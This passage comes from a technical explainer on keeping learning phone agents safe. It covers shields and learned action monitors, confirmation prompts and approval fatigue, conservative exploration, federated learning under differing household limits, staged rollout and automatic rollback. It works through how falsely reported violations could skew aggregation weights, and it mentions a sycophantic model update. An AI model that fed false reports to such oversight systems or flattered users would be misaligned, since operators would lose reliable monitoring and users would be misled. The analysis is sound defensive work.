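A *shield* is a separate program that sits between the agent and the phone. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets the agent choose freely but replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The replacing shield also works with an agent that has finished training, but the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions on its own, so the shield has to stay on permanently.

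A shield must be given a precise safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond before the agent starts exploring. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A phone shield would have to plan ahead in the same way. If an app offers a free trial that the agent cannot cancel, the shield must stop the agent from starting it, because it cannot prevent the charge later. *SeerGuard* (2026) trains a model to make such predictions for phone agents.

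The simplified model can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, but the guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something the model ruled out, everything that follows counts as safe. An app update that made a "Next" button submit a payment immediately would have this effect.

Written rules work well when the list of possible actions is short. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) let a language model adjust 18 settings on a real Android phone to save power. Rules forbade actions such as switching off accurate location during navigation. Checking actions against these rules cut the share that broke one from 17.0% to 0.59%. When the researchers told the model to disable everything regardless of the consequences, the check cut violations from 24.5% to 1.6%. The remaining violations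 involved new combinations of settings that the rules did not cover. The rules use formal logic, but a language model applies them, so the check can make mistakes.

These actions are also easy to reverse. If the screen is too dim, the user turns up the brightness, and PowerLens treats that as feedback and leaves the setting alone for the rest of the session. Shopping and messaging apps have far more possible actions, and many are harder to reverse.

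A less precise shield blocks whole categories of action. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of the company's own phones, with current apps and signed-in accounts. A safety audit checks every action and blocks anything involving private data, money or prohibited content. The company ships the same audit in its product. This protects the accounts during training, but because the agent can never press "pay", it can't learn from experience what to do when a payment fails.

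A learned shield can be more selective. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, trained a model to score the risk of each action a phone agent proposes, given the screen and the user's original request. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead. For the rest, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop. To set the threshold, the researchers use n labelled actions and choose the highest value for which

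$$\frac{h+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where h is the number of harmful labelled actions that would go ahead and α is the user's harm budget. With 1,075 labelled actions, a budget of 5% allows h to be at most 52, and a budget of 1% allows 9.

On average, the share of proposed actions that are harmful and go ahead then stays within the budget. Because the budget is a share of all proposed actions, a 1% budget allows 2% of the actions that go ahead to be harmful if the shield lets only half through. With the same budget, an errand of ten actions could include a harmful one up to 10% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble the labelled ones. CORA protects an agent whose policy stays fixed, but an exploring agent deliberately tries actions that may be rare in the labelled set.

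In tests, CORA improved decisions about when to intervene but did not reduce the overall rate of harm. On 150 phone tasks designed to lead an agent into harm, it handled 79.8% correctly, compared with 44.4% for the agent AutoGLM without a shield. But its harm rate was 4.37%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.58%. Hand-written rules did far worse, with a harm rate of 24.37%, because they did not suit the variety of real screens. CORA's rate of needless interruptions was 19.23% on the harmful tasks but only 0.42% on 150 ordinary ones.

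### Asking the user to confirm

The agent can ask the user to approve a risky action instead of blocking it. vivo's agent has one action for asking about an unclear request and another for handing control back to the user, for example before a payment or deletion.

Knowing when to ask the user seems to be a different skill from operating a phone. Nearly 40% of the tasks on vivo AI Lab's own benchmark require the agent to involve the user, and an agent fails the task if it proceeds past a decision about money or private data without asking. PhoneBuddy, another phone agent, completed 83.2% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a standard test of phone operation, but only 39.0% on vivo's benchmark. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the tests, such as vivo's longer chains of dependent steps.

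Even if an agent always asks for permission, this limits harm only when the user reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

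An automated check, acting as a learned shield, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. But the gap is large enough that a confirmation button is not sufficient protection on its own.

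The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may look more carefully at a few substantial questions than at many small ones. A grocery agent could therefore show the complete basket, price and address once, just before payment. Keeping questions to a few is harder while an agent explores, because unfamiliar actions need approval most.

Reflexive approval does further harm when an agent learns from use. In the grocery example, pressing "confirm" both authorises the order and gives the agent a reward of 1. If a user confirms the wrong basket without looking, they pay for it and also teach the agent to choose it again.

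### Keeping close to a trusted policy

*Conservative exploration* limits how much performance the agent can lose while learning. It requires a *baseline*, a policy that the operator already trusts, such as the current release of the assistant. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from simple one-step choices to tasks with many steps. For sessions of fixed length, their condition is

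$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}V(\pi_j)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V(\pi_b)\qquad\text{for every }k$$

Here V(π_j) is the expected reward of the policy used in session *j*, V(π_b) is the baseline's expected reward, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may lose.

Suppose the baseline policy earns 0.8 per session and the agent may earn at most 10% less than the baseline overall. Over 100 sessions, the baseline would earn 80, so the agent must earn at least 72. It can try policies that earn nothing in at most ten sessions, or policies that earn 0.4 in at most 20, if it uses the baseline in the rest.

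The failures can't come first, because the condition applies after every session. Each session with the baseline yields 0.8 when only 0.72 is required, which adds 0.08 to the agent's margin. A complete failure uses up 0.72 of that margin, so the agent needs nine baseline sessions before it can risk one. An experiment that turns out better than the baseline adds more than 0.08.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm decides when to explore by finding the policy that looks best under optimistic assumptions, then estimating its reward cautiously. It uses that policy only if the running total of reward would stay above the limit, and otherwise uses the baseline. They prove that, with high probability, the total never falls below the limit and the agent still learns efficiently.

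However, their main algorithm assumes that the agent can always reach any state from any other, which rules out irreversible actions such as deleting a photo. Returning to the baseline may also not help immediately if exploration has left the phone in a bad state, such as with a half-emptied shopping basket.

The condition also treats all lost reward alike. A session in which the agent finds no oat milk and one in which it sends money to a stranger may both count as 0. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) criticises a related weakness, that an agent can build up an allowance for lost reward and use it on very bad sessions later. The paper instead requires every session's expected reward to stay close to the baseline's. In the example, each session's expected reward would have to be at least 0.72, which still permits a 10%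 chance of complete failure each time.

These proofs cover environments with a limited number of states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the approach to methods that adjust a policy directly. It uses past data to estimate whether a new policy is good enough to try. The data must be varied enough to support that estimate, and a cautious baseline may not provide this variety.

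Developers of phone agents use looser safeguards. vivo AI Lab adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its state before reinforcement learning, partly to preserve the safe behavior it learned earlier. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) applies the full update after a success but limits the update after a failure, because making one bad action less likely raises the probability of everything else the model could write, including nonsense. The agent completed 51.3% of tasks in a phone emulator, compared with 32.1% for a similar method without the limit. Neither approach guarantees that an agent will earn a fixed share of the baseline's reward.

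### Practising somewhere else

The agent could make its mistakes away from users' phones, but every substitute leaves something out.

| Where the agent practises | What it may miss |
|---|---|
| An emulator, which imitates a phone in software | Logins, slow connections and unexpected pop-ups |
| The operator's own phones | Each user's accounts, contacts and habits |
| A copy of the user's device | Anything stored on other companies' servers |
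| A learned simulator | Consequences that the simulator predicts wrongly |
| Logged attempts | What would have followed from a different action |

Papoudakis and colleagues used an emulator in which each step took four to five seconds. Their agent initially completed 22.1% of tasks, but its failures hurt no one because they happened in the emulator.

*HyMobileAgent* (2026) used about 1,200 devices with real apps, 300 of them physical phones and the rest virtual machines, and about 1,000 more virtual machines with imitation apps. The physical phones often lagged or responded erratically, which rarely happens in emulators. Real apps were hard to practise on because they required logins, text-message codes and identity checks, which slowed resets.

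vivo AI Lab tested how much live practice matters. Before reinforcement learning, its agent completed 74.9% of the tasks in the company's basic benchmark. Training on logged attempts left it at 73.9%, while training with live interaction raised it to 82.0%. In a log, the next screen is always the one that followed the recorded action, so the agent never sees the result of doing something else. The comparison shows the value of interaction, but not that real phones are better than emulators, since the live environment included both.

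Copying a device lets an agent try several actions from the same starting point. *ENVS* (2026) does this with virtual desktop computers, but needs many machines running in parallel, reliable resets and an automatic test of success. A copy of a phone still contacts the same shop as the original, so if two copies place an order, the household may get two deliveries.

An agent can explore without contacting anyone by using a learned simulator, which predicts the next screen or scene. SafeDojo trains robot policies inside such a simulator and penalises unsafe behaviour there. But if a simulator of a shopping app wrongly predicted that the shop always asks for confirmation before charging, the agent could learn to tap "buy" just to see the price.

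An operator can use these substitutes to remove most crude mistakes before release. They are least useful for learning what a particular household wants, which is a main reason for training on its phone.

### Why competent agents still have to fail

Language-model agents arguably have little need to explore. They can already predict what a checkout button does, so they probably won't act at random as a robot learning from scratch might. vivo's agent, for example, could complete about three-quarters of its basic tasks before reinforcement learning began.

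This makes exploration safer, because most of the agent's experiments are sensible variations on a reasonable plan. But GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) also notes, so when success is the only reward, some attempts have to fail for the agent to learn. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures.

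Developers choose tasks the agent often fails. vivo AI Lab trains its agent on moderately difficult tasks. In each round, the agent attempts eight tasks eight times each, so if half the attempts succeed, 32 of the 64 fail. The lab removes tasks once the agent has mastered them, leaving harder ones, so the agent keeps failing even as it improves.

On a real phone, those attempts also affect one another. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every attempt. Its system usually returns to the home screen instead, so changes to files can carry over into the next attempt. Even a full reset can't delete a post the agent has already made on social media.

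Eight attempts at a grocery order could therefore result in eight deliveries. If the agent stops before paying, the items from the first attempt may still be in the basket when the second begins. The second attempt could then succeed because the items are already there, and GRPO would reward the agent for doing nothing. Beechey and colleagues have the agent set up each task and clean up afterwards, but the agent is still making mistakes and may get these steps wrong too.

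The agent could instead fill eight baskets one after another, empty each before starting the next, and let the user confirm only the best. The household would get one delivery, but a judge model would have to score the baskets the user never saw. The agent would also get only one attempt at the payment page, where mistakes are most expensive.

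## Keeping a shared policy safe on devices that differ

Two policies can each be safe for their own users, yet their average can be unsafe for one of them. Suppose one parameter sets how readily the grocery assistant buys without asking, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). A cautious household accepts at most 0.3, and its phone has learned 0.2. A relaxed household accepts up to 0.9, and its phone has learned 0.8. The server averages the two settings and sends both phones 0.5, which exceeds the cautious household's limit.

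Averaging policies can also violate a limit that every client shares. If a cart must stay out of a strip in the middle of its track, one policy may keep it to the left of the strip and another to the right, and their average may put it in the strip.

If the limit were one known number, the server could send everyone the strictest setting, but across thousands of households that setting would probably be 0. A language model has no single parameter that holds such a limit. Researchers have developed training methods for clients that differ in this way, but they tested the ones described here on control problems with two to ten clients, not on language-model agents.

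### Limits that only one client can measure

Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, introduced a version of the problem in which each client can measure only its own kind of harm, but the shared policy has to respect every client's limit. Each of N clients trains its copy of the policy to increase

$$L_i=\frac{1}{N}J_R(\pi)+\lambda_i\,\big(d_i-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

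Here J_R is the reward, which is the same for every client, J_i is client i's own cost, and d_i is the limit on that cost. The penalty weight λ_i adjusts as in constrained learning on one device. The server averages the policies, but each client keeps its own λ_i.

In the example, every breach raises the cautious household's penalty weight, so its phone sends a larger update to lower the shared setting in the next round. The relaxed household is well within its limit, so its penalty weight falls to zero. The average therefore falls gradually to 0.3, but the cautious household experiences breaches until then. Differential privacy would interfere with this because clipping every update to the same maximum length limits how much one phone can change the average.

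Jin and colleagues study N clients, each with its own limit. They prove that after T training steps, the lost reward and the amount by which the policy exceeds the limits shrink in proportion to N/√T, apart from estimation errors. Ten times as many clients could therefore need a hundred times as many steps. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every client, but no single policy can do that if one household forbids purchases without asking and another forbids interruptions.

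Their experiments used two to four limits. In Cart Pole, each of two clients had its own set of forbidden strips and allowed the cart to spend at most 20 steps in them. A policy trained under one client's limit broke the other's, while the federated policy met both and still earned the maximum reward.

### Giving less weight to clients that cause violations

Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, changed the averaging instead of the local training. In their simulation, five dairy farms charge and discharge batteries on a shared power line that can carry 12 units. The server weights each farm's policy by

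$$w_i\propto\max\big(\epsilon,\ (R_i-\alpha V_i)-\min_j(R_j-\alpha V_j)\big)$$

where R_i is the farm's average reward, V_i is its share of any overload, α is 1 and ε is a tiny number. If three farms have scores (R - αV) of -10, -12 and -14, subtracting the lowest score leaves 4, 2 and 0. The first farm gets two-thirds of the weight, the second gets a third and the last gets almost none.

This rule cut the average overload from 9.77 to 0.90 and improved the reward. With demand based on records from a Finnish farm, the overload fell from 12.90 to 2.26. The results come from only five runs and varied widely. A central controller with information about the whole grid kept the overload near 0.02.

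The rule suits farms that overload a line they all share, but it would backfire for households with different limits. At a shared setting of 0.5, the cautious household records violations and the relaxed one does not. If their rewards are equal, the server gives nearly all the weight to the relaxed household, and the shared setting moves towards 0.8.

### Putting the worst-off client first

The opposite approach gives the most weight to the client whose limit the policy breaks most badly. In Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, each client reports g_i, its cost minus its limit, and the server calculates

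$$q_i=\frac{e^{\alpha g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha g_j}},\qquad G=\sum_i q_i\,g_i$$

If G is above a small tolerance, the clients spend the round reducing their costs, and the server weights their updates by q_i. Otherwise they train for reward, with the most weight on the client doing worst.

At a setting of 0.5, the cautious household is 0.2 over its limit and the relaxed one is 0.4 under. With α at 10, the cautious household gets 99.8% of the weight and G is about 0.2, so the clients reduce costs. With α at 1, it gets only 65% and G is slightly below zero, so the server registers no violation. With a very large α, however, the weight can jump from client to client and make training oscillate.

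The worst-off client also has to take part in training. In a classification test, Luo and colleagues found that sampling fewer clients per round made it harder to keep every client within its limits. If a server picked 6,500 phones each round, as many as Google's keyboard uses, from a pool of a million, a given household would take part about once in 154 rounds.

### Rare disasters that averaging blurs

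Clients can keep their policies local and share only a *critic*, a model that predicts how well an action will turn out. But averaging the clients' critics can also distort the predictions. Suppose retrying a payment causes a loss of 100 in the worst tenth of cases on one household's app and no loss on another's. An averaged critic may predict a loss of about 50 in the worst tenth of cases, half of what the first household actually faces.

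In *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026) trained policies to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Each client also kept its recent predictions, favouring the pessimistic ones, and held its critic within a band around them after each round of averaging. They tested this on a grid with hidden hazards and on simulated motorway driving.

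| Task | Clients | Method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms on one power line | 5 | Plain averaging | -50.7 | 9.77 |
| Farms on one power line | 5 | Reward minus penalty | -16.1 | 0.90 |
| Cart Pole, varied gravity | 10 | Limit on the average client | 61.0 | 379.2 |
| Cart Pole, varied gravity | 10 | Worst-off client first | 69.7 | 306.6 |
| Grid with hazards | 6 | Plain averaging of critics | 555 | 2.4% of attempts |
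| Grid with hazards | 6 | Worst outcomes and band | 436 | 1.7% of attempts |
| Motorway driving | 5 | Plain averaging of critics | 27.8 | 73.6% of attempts |
| Motorway driving | 5 | Worst outcomes and band | 31.2 | 65.3% of attempts |

The units differ between tasks, and the Cart Pole figures are for the worst-off client. Every method reduced violations, but none came close to eliminating them in these tests. The motorway agent still crashed in almost two-thirds of attempts. The difference in Cart Pole reward is small compared with the variation between runs, but on the grid the extra safety reduced the reward by about a fifth. Sharing helped on the grid, since clients that trained alone had disasters in 3.2% of attempts.

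### When a client misreports its violations

Haider and Mason's coordinator calculates the overload itself because it observes what all the farms do. On a phone, usually only the phone can detect whether the agent broke a household's limit, so the server would have to rely on the phone's report. Haider and Mason did not test false reports, but we can calculate the effect of one from their formula. Suppose five clients have scores from -10 to -14, and the lowest-scoring one falsely reports no violations and a huge reward, which raises its score to 100. Its share of the weight rises from almost nothing to 95%.

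With the worst-client rule, an attacker would exaggerate its violations instead. If 99 honest clients are each 0.1 under their limits and one attacker reports being 1 over, the attacker gets 99.8% of the weight when α is 10. G also stays above the tolerance, so every round is used to reduce costs and the policy stops learning its task. Understating violations does less visible harm, because the server has no sign that a household needs protection.

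The operator could cap each client's weight at, say, ten times the average. This would stop the attacker, but in a large fleet, a single household that really was being harmed could not change the policy either. Jin and colleagues' method is less exposed because the server can weight all policies equally and doesn't need reports of violations, though an attacker can still send a poisoned policy.

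Secure aggregation could work with the worst-client rule. Each phone could multiply its update by e^{αg} before masking it, and the server would need only the totals of the multiplied updates and of the multipliers. But the server could not identify a phone that sent a false report, and clipping the multiplied updates for privacy would remove much of the weighting.

### Small rates on a large fleet

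Even a harm rate of one in 10,000 sessions means 1,000 harms a day across a million devices that each run ten sessions a day.

It is also easy to miss in testing. If each session causes harm with probability p, the chance of n sessions without any harm is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

If each session independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean sessions, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean sessions, and a fleet running 10 million sessions a day would still have about ten harms a day at that rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 sessions would show no harm about 37% of the time.

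The sessions also have to come from enough different devices. If an update harms only the one household in 1,000 that uses an unusual shopping app, a test on 300 devices has a 74% chance of including no such household, however many sessions each device runs. By the same 3/n rule, the operator needs about 3,000 randomly chosen devices to be 95% sure of including at least one.

Developers can sometimes estimate how likely rare failures are before they occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually answered safely. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability changes predictably as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces harm once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The pattern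 then predicts about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test requests resemble real ones. It also needs the probability of harm for each request. An operator could estimate this for a shopping agent by repeating errands in an emulator, but not in a real shop.

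Finding examples of rare failures still takes many samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods that train a model to produce a chosen rare behaviour realistically, so that developers can study it before release. None of the earlier training methods in the comparison beat the simple baseline of sampling the original model until the behaviour appears and then training on those examples. To collect 100 examples of a one-in-a-million failure this way, a developer would need about 100 million samples.

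### Releasing a new policy in stages

An operator can limit the damage from an unknown fault by sending a new policy to a small random group of phones first and enlarging the group only if the results are good. The table assumes ten sessions per phone per day.

| Phones with the new policy | Sessions per day | Rate that one clean day rules out | Harms per day if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
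| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1,000 |

The early stages catch common faults while few phones are exposed. Ruling out a fault rate of one in a million takes 30 clean days with 10,000 phones or three with 100,000. Each stage should also last longer than people take to notice the harm. If households notice double charges only on a monthly statement, a clean first day is weak evidence that none occurred.

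Testing in stages conflicts with fast learning, because every new policy needs fresh evidence. In a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a million phones would complete about 2.1 million sessions, too few to rule out a one-in-a-million harm even if every phone had the new version. A federated operator could let a small group of volunteers train each new policy and give everyone else a version that has passed all the stages, but the volunteers would then bear most of the risk.

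Staged release catches only the harms that the operator measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its user trial, and it would probably have passed a larger trial that used the same measure of success. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, which came only after the update had become the default model in a product with 500 million weekly users.

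### Rolling back automatically

Public complaints arrive slowly, so the server should return phones to the previous policy when harms reach a set threshold. Suppose the old policy causes harm in one of every 10,000 sessions, and 10,000 phones try the new one for a day, averaging ten sessions each. If the new policy is no worse, the operator should expect about ten harms, and a threshold of 20 would cause a false alarm in about one release in 300. If the new policy is three times as harmful, the count would reach 20 about 98% of the time.

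A phone can roll back quickly only if it keeps the previous policy in storage. If it also has a personal adapter, it must keep the adapter version trained with that policy, because an adapter may work badly with a different policy. The server must discard the updates that phones computed while running the faulty policy, or the next release may bring back the same fault.

Attackers could abuse the trigger by sending false reports of harm, which could block every improvement. If each phone can report at most one harm a day and the operator picks phones at random, an attacker with 300 phones among a million would have about three in a group of 10,000. That is usually too few to raise the number of reported harms from 10 to 20.

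### Limits that no update can override

A policy can pass every stage and still be unsafe for a cautious household, because fleet-wide averages hardly reflect that household's limit on risk. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its statement about the model's update, that "a single default can't capture every preference". OpenAI was writing about personality rather than safety, but the same applies to how much risk a household accepts.

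The phone can apply the household's own limit after it receives the shared policy. In the opening example, it would take the lower of 0.5 and 0.3. For a real agent, a separate program like the shields described earlier would check each action against a spending cap, a list of permitted shops and a list of actions that need confirmation. New policies would contain only model weights, so they could not change this program. The operator could tighten the limits remotely, but only the user could relax them, and only on the phone.

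The policy should also receive the limits as input, so that it can plan within them instead of repeatedly running into them. When the program blocks an action, the phone should count the attempt as a failure, not discard it as Cursor mistakenly did with invalid tool calls.

Local limits restrict the harm to each household, and staged release limits how many households a faulty policy can reach. If each phone can spend at most $50 a day, a faulty policy could waste $50 million a day across a million phones, but at most $500,000 across 10,000. A program can enforce a spending cap far more reliably than a rule against tactless messages, so some limits that people care about will still depend on the policy itself.

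### Counting harms without seeing sessions

All of this requires the operator to count harms, which is difficult if it can't read anyone's sessions. Each phone could check for refunds, cancelled orders, reversed actions and blocked purchases, then send a 1 if it found any that day and a 0 otherwise. Secure aggregation would show the server only the total.

The rollback threshold of 20 still works if each phone adds only a small share of the privacy noise. Then, for 10,000 phones at ε = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 141 if every phone adds the full amount.

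Even the smaller noise weakens claims about safety. When the noisy total is zero, the true count could easily be two, and from two harms in n sessions the operator can conclude only that the rate is below about 6/n. The operator therefore needs about twice as many sessions as a calculation that ignores the noise would suggest. Daily reports also weaken privacy, since an ε of 1 per day can add up to 7 in a week. Weekly reports would weaken it less but would delay a rollback.

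The noise hides harm to small groups, just as it hides other rare dangers. If 100 of the 10,000 phones use an unusual shopping app and the update harms one of them, the count for that app is 1, give or take 1.4. The operator can't reliably tell that from zero, so it has to wait for more data or test the app directly.

Google already uses this kind of private counting for Android's safety features, as Gascón and Raykova describe, but it can count only harms that someone has thought to define. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a method that could also find unexpected failures. It uses protected hardware to learn how people use AI features on their devices and where those features fail. Developers see only noisy totals, so the method could reveal a new kind of failure only if it affects many people.
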